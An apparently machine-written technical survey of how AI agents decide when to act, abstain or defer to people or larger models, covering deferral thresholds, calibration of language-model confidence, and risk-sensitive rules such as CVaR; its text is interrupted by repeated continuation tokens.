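The confidence rule can fail badly when the helper is a specialist. One experiment paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on every available dog image but only 2% or 4% of the other images. The confidence rule sent many non-dog images to the dog specialist. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence deferred mainly dogs and was clearly more accurate for the same number of deferrals. However, it had to run the specialist on every image, which defeats the purpose of deferring selectively.

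To avoid this, they trained a small extra network on past cases. In one version, the network learns to predict a score of 1 if only the second classifier was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. In use, it needs only the first classifier's output. These networks beat the confidence rule with specialists, with random labels, and when the mix of classes changed between training and testing. They added little when both classifiers were generalists, and in one specialist test the network fitted its training cases closely but did poorly on new ones.

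Developers can also train the agent and its deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) includes a setting that makes the agent focus on examples the expert gets wrong, since the expert can handle the rest.

All these rules depend on estimated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Recalibrating the probabilities may not be enough, because calibration alone can't fix a wrong ranking of cases (Rabanser, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025), and an agent needs that ranking to choose which cases to hand over.

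It is also hard in practice for the agent to learn when help is worthwhile, because ordinary records don't show what the helper would have done in cases that the agent handled alone.

### A limit on missed help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) address this obstacle in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. Their agent first answers alone. It can then seek support, such as a person's advice, more test results or a database query, and answer again. The designer decides when the second answer counts as a material improvement.

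The value of support is the probability of such an improvement, given the task and the agent's first answer. It therefore depends on both the agent and the helper. The main error is missed support, which occurs when the agent acts alone although support would have improved its answer. The agent's problem is to

minimise how often it seeks support, subject to Pr(acts alone | support would have helped) ≤ ε,

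where ε is a limit chosen by the operator.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to seek support whenever its value is above some threshold. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. The value of support is 0.8 in 10 of them, 0.3 in 30 and 0.05 in 60, so support would help in about 8, 9 and 3 tasks, or 20 in total. If ε is 15%, the agent may miss 3 of the 20, so it should seek support only in the 40 tasks where the value is 0.8 or 0.3. All requests are equally burdensome, so the agent should make them where they are most likely to help.

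With this formulation, an operator doesn't have to put a price on a person's time, which may be hard to do. But it counts improvements without measuring their size. In the example with two helpers, the value of support is 0.3 for the person who can tell the outcomes apart and 0 for the one who can't, which ranks them correctly. It would still be 0.3 if the possible loss were $5 instead of $600, although asking would then cost more than it could save. Kiyani and colleagues suggest possibly extending the formulation with a graded measure of improvement.

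#### How the algorithm finds the threshold

The agent doesn't know the true value of support and can't see which improvements it missed. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS), deals with this by sometimes asking at random:

1. The agent gives the task a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the value of support.
2. If the score is at or above the current threshold, the agent seeks support. If it is below, the agent still does so with a small probability μ, such as 10%.
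3. After seeking support, the agent checks whether its answer improved. If it didn't, the threshold stays the same.
4. If the answer improved and the score was at or above the threshold, the agent raises the threshold by step × ε, where the step is a small number set in advance.
5. If the answer improved and the score was below the threshold, the agent lowers the threshold by step × (1 − μ − ε) / μ.
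6. The agent can also use each result to improve its scoring formula.

With a step of 0.01, μ = 10% and ε = 20%, the threshold rises by 0.002 or falls by 0.07. The fall is much larger partly because the agent checks only one in ten of its low-scoring tasks, so each improvement it finds there represents about ten.

The algorithm limits missed support even if the scores are poor or the tasks change over time. Poor scores lead to more requests, not more missed support. The guarantee is loose, however. The missed share can exceed ε by a margin whose main term is

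√(8 × ln(4/δ) / (μ × N)),

where N is the number of tasks in which support would have helped and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With μ = 10% and δ = 5%, this is still about 19 percentage points after 10,000 such tasks. A higher μ tightens the guarantee but makes the agent ask more often when it doesn't need help.

#### Do models know when to ask?

Kiyani and colleagues tested four tasks. In medical diagnosis, support meant further answers, examination findings and laboratory results. For questions about tables, it meant running a database query. For household robot plans, it meant the locations of objects and other constraints in the home, and for hard mathematics problems, hints from a stronger model. The three agents were language models from 2024 and 2025 and were well behind the best models of late 2026.

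Each model first decided when to ask for support. The last column of the table gives the share of helpful support that a model would miss if it asked just as often but at random.

| Model and task | Support would help | Model asked | Missed support | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, diagnosis | 11% | 23% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tables | 24% | 76% | 11% | 24% |
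| Qwen-2.5-7B, robot plans | 42% | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 17% | 28% | 71% | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, tables | 19% | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, robot plans | 51% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20% | 54% | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tables | 17% | 30% | 63% | 70% |
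| GPT-4o-mini, robot plans | 61% | 49% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 13% | 53% | 37% | 47% |

In three of the twelve tests, the models' choices about when to ask for help were no better than random, and in most of the others they were only somewhat better. Qwen asked for help with 42% of robot plans, almost exactly the share in which help was useful, but mostly with the wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute. On the mathematics problems, the models had to estimate how likely an expert's help was to lead them to a different, correct answer. Gemini's estimates were much the same whether or not help turned out to be useful.

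Kiyani and colleagues then ran SOS with ε set to each model's own rate of missed support, and compared how often the agents asked. A score learned from a numerical representation of the task text led to fewer requests than letting the model decide when to ask in all twelve tests. A score that started from the model's stated confidence and learned to correct it led to fewer requests in eleven. Uncorrected confidence gave erratic results and sometimes led to more requests. These comparisons use the best-performing variants of each score. SOS can therefore reduce requests, but some of the error targets were very lenient, and an agent that misses 71% of useful help would not be safe to rely on.

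For Gemini on the diagnosis task, a score based only on the patient's description worked as well as one that also used the model's diagnosis. An agent may therefore be able to decide whether to ask before it works out an answer, although this was a single test.

The missed-support error also does not count cases in which support makes an answer worse. Extra evidence corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but Qwen's overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the evidence must have turned about 11% of its diagnoses from right to wrong. An agent could meet a strict limit on missed support in this task and still be less accurate than if it had never asked for help. The rule that compares expected losses counts this harm because it subtracts the expected loss with help from the expected loss without it.

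### When abstaining makes learning easier

The agent may also have to learn from past records which of two actions suits each case. In medical records, for example, each patient received one of two treatments, and nobody knows how they would have done with the other. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study an agent that chooses a treatment or abstains. Abstaining earns the average of the two expected outcomes plus a fixed bonus p, as if the agent handed the case to someone who chooses slightly better than a coin toss.

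If the expected outcomes differ by t, the better treatment beats their average by t/2, so abstaining is best when t is below 2p. This condition doesn't depend on the spread of outcomes, so even if patients' results vary widely under both treatments, the agent should choose the one that is clearly better on average.

The agent has to estimate all this from data, which it does as follows:

1. On half of the records, it finds the policy with the best estimated result in some permitted class, such as small decision trees.
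2. It collects the other policies whose estimated results are too close to the best to rule out.
3. It changes each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the other half of the records, it chooses the changed policy with the best result, counting the bonus.

The agent abstains only where plausible policies recommend different treatments. It responds to epistemic uncertainty about what to do, so it does not abstain when models disagree about the size of a gain but recommend the same action.

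Sawarni and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy in the class that never abstains. They prove that its shortfall is at most of order 1 / (p × n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of records. Without the bonus, the limit is of order 1 / √n, which is generally the best possible. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the limit about a hundred times smaller with the bonus, but only ten times smaller without it. The bonus helps because the agent doesn't have to get the hardest cases to learn right, which are those where the two treatments are almost equally good.

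The theorem assumes that the helper earns the bonus whenever the agent abstains. It doesn't show that a real doctor would, and the guarantee weakens as the bonus shrinks. If abstaining brings no bonus, the method still achieves the slower rate, so trying it does little harm.

An agent can also hand the cases it abstains on to an existing policy instead of a person. Sawarni and colleagues do this, and adopt the combination of new and old policies only if separate data show an improvement with 95% confidence. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, their method found improvements more often than three alternatives and adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler method without abstention did better.

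### A truck that stops when it is unsure

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) make the most direct comparison between a lower risk level and a fallback in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. They trained agents to drive a simulated 12-metre truck across an intersection where other vehicles have priority and buildings hide some of them. Every second, the agent can stop, keep its speed or go. It earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss.

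They compared two ways to make the truck safer. One was to train an implicit quantile network at a lower α, and the other was to train it at α = 1 and add a backup policy. Under the backup policy, the truck stops before the intersection if the standard deviation of the predicted return exceeds a threshold and the truck can still stop in time. Otherwise it follows the agent's choice, even if the standard deviation is high, because braking too late could leave it standing in the path of other cars.

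They also built Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN), an agent made of ten quantile networks. The spread between quantiles measures chance, and disagreement between the networks' average returns measures epistemic uncertainty, so each can have its own threshold. The table gives results in dense traffic, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test drives each.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
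|---|---|---|
| One network, α = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| One network, α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| One network, α = 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| One network, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| One network, α = 1, stop if return spread > 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| One network, α = 1, stop if return spread > 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| One network, α = 1, stop if return spread > 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| EQN, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
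| EQN, stop if return spread > 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, stop if return spread > 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, stop if return spread > 1.5 or disagreement > 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With one network, the threshold matched the collision rate of α = 0.1 and saved about 6 seconds per crossing. Hoel and colleagues also point out that an operator can change the threshold after training, while each α needs a newly trained agent. The speed advantage didn't carry over to EQN, which, with a return threshold of 1.5, was slower than the single network at α = 0.1 and no safer.

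Spread probably worked well here because of how the rewards were set. A successful crossing earns at most 10 points, so a wide forecast nearly always means a chance of collision rather than of an unusually good result. If returns were simply 10 or −10, a chance k of collision would give a variance of 400 × k × (1 − k). A threshold of 2 on the standard deviation would then stop the truck when the chance of collision was above about 1%, and a threshold of 3 when it was above about 2.3%. Discounting and near misses change these figures, but the threshold still acts mainly as a limit on the chance of harm. It would not do so for an agent that might earn anything from $100 to $700, because a wide forecast there could reflect only the size of the gain.

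#### Faster cars than in training

Hoel and colleagues tested the disagreement threshold with cars that drove faster than any the agents had met in training. They raised the cars' top speed in steps from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars wouldn't add uncertainty from chance.

Without a threshold, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. A strict enough threshold kept them close to zero, both for EQN and for an ensemble that predicted only average returns. But stopping also meant that the truck more often failed to cross within the time limit of 100 steps. A driver who could judge the cars' speed might have got it across safely.

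To help the ensemble detect unfamiliar situations, each network included a second, untrained network with fixed random weights. This made the ten networks disagree more in situations outside their training. With too few networks in the ensemble, or too little weight on the untrained networks, the truck missed dangerous situations.

Disagreement also helped in ordinary dense traffic, where adding its threshold to EQN's return threshold of 1.5 cut collisions from 0.3% to 0.0% and added only 1.7 seconds. Tightening the return threshold to 1 instead had the same effect on collisions but added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that agents seldom see some dangerous situations in training, so their networks still disagree about them.

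Later systems, such as Singi and colleagues' maze agent and *ReDAct*, used similar thresholds to call a helper instead of stopping.

### Caution and handing over need separate settings

In the truck experiment, lowering α and tightening the return threshold both reduce collisions but make the task take longer, so an operator could use either one to balance time against collisions. This works because the backup policy only stops the truck, which a cautious agent can do by itself. A person who knows something the agent doesn't can do more than stop the truck, and changing α doesn't give the agent that knowledge.

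In the example with two helpers, suppose the agent scores each option by CVaR and the available person can tell the outcomes apart. The $40 fee counts as part of the result.

| α | Act alone | Ask the person | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $170 | $0 | ask |
| 0.5 | −$240 | $80 | $0 | ask |
| 0.25 | −$600 | −$40 | $0 | abstain |

If nobody were available, the agent would act at α = 1 and abstain at the two lower levels. With the knowledgeable person available, it should ask at α = 1, even though it isn't averse to risk there, because the person raises the average result. Below an α of about 0.35, the agent won't ask, because in the worst quarter of cases the person refuses the action and the agent has paid $40 for nothing. An operator who lowers α to make the agent consult people more often may therefore get an agent that consults them less.

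## Can language-model agents use the same rule?

A language-model agent can use the rule if it has a forecast of what its action will do, but most of these agents don't. They write their next action as text, such as a command or a message, and the model's probabilities are for which words come next. An agent about to run a command that clears old files from a server therefore has no 5% quantile to check. Designers use substitutes, most of which estimate the chance that the agent is wrong but not how much harm the error would do.

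### What the substitutes measure

| Substitute | Example for the file-clearing command | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated range | The model is 90% sure that 200 to 900 files will go | Quantiles of the quantity it was asked about |
| Stated probability | The model is 95% sure that the command is right | The chance of the event it was asked about |
| Token probabilities | The model gave each word of the command a high probability | How predictable the wording was |
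| Disagreement | Seven runs out of ten produce this command | How much the answer varies |
| Separate predictor | A simulation shows which files will go | The consequences of the action |

Token probabilities can be low for harmless reasons, such as when two equally good commands split the probability between them. Disagreement between runs or models can be low because they all make the same mistake. A stated probability applies only to the question the agent was asked. If an agent says it is 95% sure it chose the right command to delete some files, that doesn't tell us whether someone still needs them.

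A model that can assign probabilities to a list of options could, in principle, supply a full forecast. The options would be ranges of loss, such as nothing, up to $100, up to $10,000, and above that. The probabilities would form a histogram, from which quantiles could be estimated. None of the working systems described below does this.

### Stated ranges are too narrow

Several groups have asked language models for ranges and counted how often the true value fell inside.

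*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search older news articles. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) had agents analyse data tables to estimate the effect of one thing on another. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for rough orders of magnitude, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania.

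| Model | Task | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | News forecasts | 90% | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | News forecasts | 90% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | News forecasts | 90% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | News forecasts | 90% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | News forecasts | 90% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Population statistics | 95% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Population statistics | 95% | 20.0% |
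| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Population statistics | 95% | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Causal effects | 95% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Orders of magnitude | 99% | 64% |

The tasks differ too much to rank models across studies, but the error is always in the same direction. Newer models did better than their predecessors on the news forecasts, but GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in the table, still missed more than half the time. On the same benchmark, it got 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks correct, including those where the right response was to abstain because the data couldn't answer the question. Recognising an unanswerable question is evidently a different skill from judging how far off an estimate may be.

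Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't consistently improve coverage. On the news forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed at about 77%.

The results on orders of magnitude are a particular problem for an agent with an adjustable risk level. GPT-4o-mini's ranges covered 63% of answers at a 90% target, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The lower end of a 90% range should be the 5% quantile, and that of a 99% range the 0.5% quantile. If both ranges miss the answer about equally often, an operator who lowers α from 0.05 to 0.005 may get hardly any extra caution. The newer models in *QuantSightBench* did widen their ranges when asked for more confidence, but the ranges still covered too few answers at every level.

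The width of a stated range may still be useful. On the news forecasts, all 11 models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off. Some of that link could be arithmetic, because Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true value, so an overestimate increases both. If the link is real, the ranges mostly need widening. Hobor and colleagues brought most of their ranges close to 95% coverage with a correction based on past errors.

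*LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, takes a central estimate from the model but looks up the spread in a fixed table, according to the kind of evidence behind the estimate. It does not use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

### Probabilities are better, with correction

When the answer is a single whole number, a system can get a forecast distribution directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the token for each possible number. Epstein and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini's order-of-magnitude estimates, and coverage rose to 85% for a 90% target, 89% for a 95% target and 90% for a 99% target.

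But token probabilities don't always beat stated ones. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on yes-or-no forecasting questions by their calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. For Llama 3.3 70B, the error was 11.9 percentage points for stated probabilities, 9.9 for the average of ten runs and 26.5 for the probability the model gave to the word "true" when judging its own answer. Correcting the stated probabilities with a simple curve fitted to past results cut their error to 5.1 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same correction cut the error from 10.4 to 3.4, below the human baseline of 5.5.

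The correction improved the model's calibration but not its ability to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the higher probability to the right one 72% of the time, both before and after the correction. The human figure was 96%.

Longer reasoning can make stated probabilities worse too. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reasoning versions of models were more overconfident on prediction markets because they grew more confident without new evidence.

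Developers now also build decision models, which return a probability for each option in a list in one pass, without writing any text. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 27-billion-parameter model has a calibration error of 2.0 points and a typical response time of 93 milliseconds. An agent could consult such a model before every action.

Calibration error can hide mistakes that cancel out across cases. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by simulating the cases, so they know the exact probability for each one. For example, one memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow in a recession, whose true chance of default is 12.3%. They gave 16 models 25 past memos with their outcomes and measured how far each model's probabilities were from the true ones. General language models came closest, with GPT-5.6 Terra the most accurate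 on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on credit risk and detecting hidden messages. Most of the models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy were decision models. The credit-risk forecasts concern a consequence of lending, and a lender can multiply the chance of default by the size of the loan to estimate the expected loss.

### ReDAct: passing a step to a larger model

*ReDAct* uses token probabilities to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. At each step:

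1. The small model writes out its reasoning about the situation.
2. In a separate call, it writes an action. The system takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability and averages the results. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.34.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
4. If the score is above it, the large model reasons from scratch and the agent carries out its action instead.

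The designers score only the action because its score distinguished wrong steps from right ones better than the reasoning's score did. They let a small model take 2,411 steps and had GPT-5.2 mark each as right or wrong. When a wrong step was paired with a right one, the wrong step had the higher action score 68% of the time and the higher reasoning score 62% of the time. The designers set the threshold using the same 100 practice episodes, aiming for five calls to the large model per episode.

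In the table, the small model is Qwen3-80B and the large one is GPT-5.2. The household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, are text-based. In the grid task, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal.

| Agent | Household success | Grid success | Household cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% | $9.22 |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% | $14.15 |
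| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% | $45.21 |

On the household tasks, ReDAct matched the large model at about a third of the cost, calling it on about 15% of steps. On the grid, it scored 4 points below the large model. Random calls produced most of the improvement in both tasks, so much of the benefit comes from calling the large model at all. Using the uncertainty score to choose when to call it added 2 to 4 points here and beat random calls in every pairing of models, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

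The calls on household tasks came mostly late in an episode. The designers attribute this to the small model becoming less certain as it gets deeper into a bad plan. If so, the signal may come after the mistake that matters, which is tolerable when the agent has put a mug in the wrong cupboard but not when it has deleted something.

### Conformal Social Choice: acting when one answer is left

A group of models can agree and still be wrong. Conformal Social Choice, a method from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, is meant to catch such cases on multiple-choice questions:

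1. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer a question over four rounds. After the first, each sees a summary of the others' reasoning. In every round, each model states a probability for every option.
2. The system averages the three models' probabilities.
3. It keeps every option whose average is above a threshold, which it has set on past questions so that the right answer survives about 95% of the time.
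4. If one option is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, it sends them to a person as a shortlist. If none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

In a test on 4,158 questions from eight subjects, the models ended up unanimous but wrong on 586. The method flagged 81.9% of these for human review, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the models were unanimous and right. From these two groups, a reviewer would see about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones, or roughly two false alarms for each error.

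The results varied widely by subject. In law, the models sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability, so the threshold had to fall to 0.3% to keep it in the set. That left about seven of the ten options in the set on average. The method flagged 97.5% of the unanimous errors in law but also 95.9% of the unanimous correct answers, and acted alone on only 6.2% of questions. In mathematics, the models were right so often that the threshold could be 26%. This usually left one option, and the method flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous errors.

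The 95% guarantee limits how often the right answer drops out of the set, not how often the system is wrong when it acts, so both results are consistent with it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops the discussion as soon as one option is left, though in practice 90% to 97% of the answers that version gave before the final round were correct, depending on the subject.

A much simpler rule is to act only if the top option's average probability is at least 95%. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers. The more elaborate method's main practical advantage is its shortlist.

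### Budgeted act-or-defer: learning from similar cases

Much the same team describes a method that does limit wrong actions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use the same three models and let an operator state a budget, the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong. After each round:

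1. The system sums up the discussion in two numbers, the average probability of the top option and its lead over the next.
2. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 past questions with the most similar numbers and calculates how often the top option was right.
3. It subtracts one allowance because those questions are only similar and another because the sample is finite. The highest of the three results is its lower bound on the chance of being right.
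4. It acts if the bound reaches a threshold. Otherwise it continues the discussion, and after the fourth round it defers to a person.

The system subtracts 3 points from the budget for bad luck in the past data and 2 points for information lost in step 1. The threshold is 100% minus the remainder, so a budget of 22% gives a threshold of 83%. Suppose the top option was right in 95% of the 512 most similar cases. Subtracting allowances of 2 points for similarity and 7.6 points for sampling gives a bound of about 85%, which is above the threshold, so the system acts.

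| Benchmark | Budget | Wrong if it always acted | Acted on | Right when it acted | Acted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional subjects) | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |

The system used only about a tenth of each budget, but the budgets were so generous that, in every row, a system that acted on all its final answers would have stayed within them too. The guarantee therefore required nothing beyond what the models already achieved, and the low error rates come from the caution built into the bound. These settings also rule out a strict budget. Even if all 512 similar cases had been right, the bound could not exceed about 92%, so the system would never act with a budget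 below about 13%.

On two harder benchmarks with fewer past questions, the search for a suitable budget gave 76% and 77%. Wang and colleagues treat these figures as a warning that there is too little evidence to act on, not as recommended budgets.

They also tuned ordinary confidence thresholds to act on the same share of questions, and accuracy was then within 1.6 points of their method's in every comparison. The method's advantage is that it turns a stated budget into a threshold without a separate search for each task. Its guarantee depends on the two allowances being large enough, which the data can cast doubt on but never confirm.

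### Robots that act, ask or request a correction

A robot can be unsure because the instruction is vague or because it can't do the task, and these call for different kinds of help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that separates them:

1. The robot's control program proposes several possible movements.
2. A world model, which predicts what the camera would see, plays out each one.
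3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, for example that the robot inserts the block into the back left hole.
4. The same kind of model gives a probability to each description as the best match for the instruction, and to a further option, "none of the above".
5. The system keeps the options above a threshold set on past tasks. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to guide its movements and learns from the correction.

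In their example, a user tells the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The left and right holes get probabilities of 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the user names a hole that none of the proposed movements reaches, "none of the above" gets 0.87, so asking what the user meant would not help.

Because a task involves several such choices, Yuan and colleagues find the lowest probability the vision-language model gave a correct option at any point in each past task, and set the threshold from those values. The guarantee then covers whole tasks, provided new tasks resemble the past ones. They report a 30% improvement on ambiguous instructions over earlier methods that used the model's choice without calibration, and fewer requests for burdensome physical corrections.

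### What abstaining costs

A system that abstains more will usually make fewer errors, so the number of correct answers it gives up matters as much as the number of errors. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured both for 11 models on 817 questions about common misconceptions. Before answering, each model listed the facts it would need and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 1. It answered only if its average confidence was at least 0.9.

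Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. The models abstained on about 100 questions each, and they had answered 68.7% of those correctly when made to answer. Correct answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%, so the models lost about two correct answers for each error they avoided. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, abstaining is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good.

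The number of correct answers lost for each error avoided varied a lot. For GPT-5.5 it was about 3.5. It was far lower for five models together on 300 ordinary factual questions with free-form answers, where abstaining cut errors from 41.2% to 27.4% and correct answers only from 58.8% to about 56%. Few correct answers were lost there because the models were wrong so often to begin with.

The threshold also gave only coarse control over how often the models answered. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because most of the models' confidence ratings were above 0.8. Nearly all the useful adjustment happened between 0.8 and 0.9.

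### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

When an agent abstains, a person has to handle the case, and comparisons between agents should include the cost of that person's time. READY, a framework from Scale AI described in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), includes this cost. An organisation first states how reliable the combined system of agent and reviewer must be, what review costs, and which review rules it would consider. READY then runs the agent on sample cases, finds the cheapest rule that meets the reliability target, and tests that rule, unchanged, on new cases. The combined system qualifies only if the new results statistically support the claim that it meets the target.

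Their example is a clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's record and decides, for instance, whether the patient had a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a stated confidence, and the review rule decides which verdicts go to a clinician. Across 750 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. An organisation that chose by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more review.

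### The same chance of error, very different harm

ReDAct, Conformal Social Choice, budgeted act-or-defer and the self-questioning method all rely on the probability of being wrong or a proxy for it. Yuan and colleagues' robot predicts consequences, but it imagines only one result per movement and checks only whether that result fits the instruction, so a block in the wrong hole counts the same as a block dropped on someone's hand. READY can account for severity with an optional limit on the CVaR of losses. That limit helps choose the review rule for a whole workflow from sample cases, so it protects against a rare disaster only if those cases include one.

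Suppose an agent has two tasks, each worth $10 if it goes well. One is to send a routine message, with a 2% chance of a typo that costs $5. The other is to tidy up a server, with a 2% chance of deleting a database that would cost $500,000 to replace.

| Score | Message | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 98% | 98% |
| 5% quantile (VaR) | $10 | $10 |
| Average | $9.70 | −$9,990 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | $4 | −$199,994 |

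An agent that considers only its chance of being right treats the two tasks alike. So does an agent that has a full forecast but acts on its 5% quantile, because a 2% risk is too unlikely to affect that quantile. An agent that acts on the average or the CVaR distinguishes the tasks.

If a review costs $20 and the reviewer would catch any mistake, the message is never worth reviewing, because even a typo that was sure to occur would cost less than the review. The server task is worth reviewing whenever the chance of deletion is above 0.004%. No model's confidence is reliable at that scale, and the 2-point calibration error reported for GLiDE is 500 times that threshold. The agent should therefore ask before every such task, however sure it is, or reduce the harm by making a backup first. If restoring the database from the backup would cost $200, review is worthwhile only when the chance of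 deletion is above 10%, so at 2% the agent can go ahead.

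## What happens when the quantiles are wrong?

Forecast errors do most harm to a cautious agent when they make its ranges too narrow. The agent then takes risks that its risk level should have ruled out, and if it also sets that level from the spread, it will allow itself too much risk in the first place. Good average calibration gives only limited protection because the agent acts on the forecasts that look safe, which are not a typical sample and include some that look safe only because they are wrong.

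### From forecast error to decision error

Suppose a gain follows a bell curve, and the forecast has the right centre but half the true standard deviation. The forecast 5% quantile then lies 0.82 true standard deviations below the centre instead of 1.64, so outcomes fall below it about a fifth of the time. The relative error is larger at more cautious quantiles. Outcomes fall below the 25% quantile 37% of the time, one and a half times as often as forecast, and below the 1% quantile 12% of the time, twelve times as often as forecast.

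The crude spread-adjusted rule from the start scores an action by its median if the 5–95% spread is at most $100 and by its 5% quantile otherwise. Suppose the true standard deviation is $50, which makes the true spread $164. With a correct forecast, the agent acts only if the average gain is above $82. If the forecast standard deviation is only $25, an agent with a fixed 5% level acts when the average gain is above $41. The spread-adjusted agent acts on any positive average gain, because the forecast spread is now $82 and it switches to the median. It therefore acts when a correct forecast would have led it to hold back for average gains between $0 and $82, a range twice as wide as the fixed-level agent's $41 to $82. At an average gain of $30, only the spread-adjusted agent acts, and the true chance of a loss is 27%.

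The same double error costs the newsvendor money. In the earlier example, where the true standard deviation is 40, the best order is 151, with an expected cost of $70. If the forecast puts the standard deviation at 20, the seller orders only 126 and the expected cost rises to $89. If the seller also drops from the 90% level to the 75% level because the forecast looks narrow, the order falls to 113 and the expected cost rises to $115.

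### Acting on the narrowest ranges

An agent's 90% ranges can cover 90% of outcomes on average but fewer in the cases where it acts. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and the ranges cover 100% of outcomes in one kind and 80% in the other, so average coverage is exactly 90%. Suppose also that the agent acts only on the narrower half of its ranges, and that nine in ten of those come from the 80% kind. Coverage is then 82% where the agent acts and 98% where it holds back.

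A forecaster's quantiles can be right on average but wrong for the forecasts an agent acts on, even if every case is equally uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is always the same, but the forecaster puts it at 80% of its true value in half of the forecasts and at 153% in the other half. Outcomes fall below the 5% quantile 9.4% of the time in the first half and 0.6% in the second, so the average is 5% and the forecaster passes a calibration test. If an agent acts only on the narrow forecasts, outcomes will fall below the 5% quantile almost twice as often as stated.

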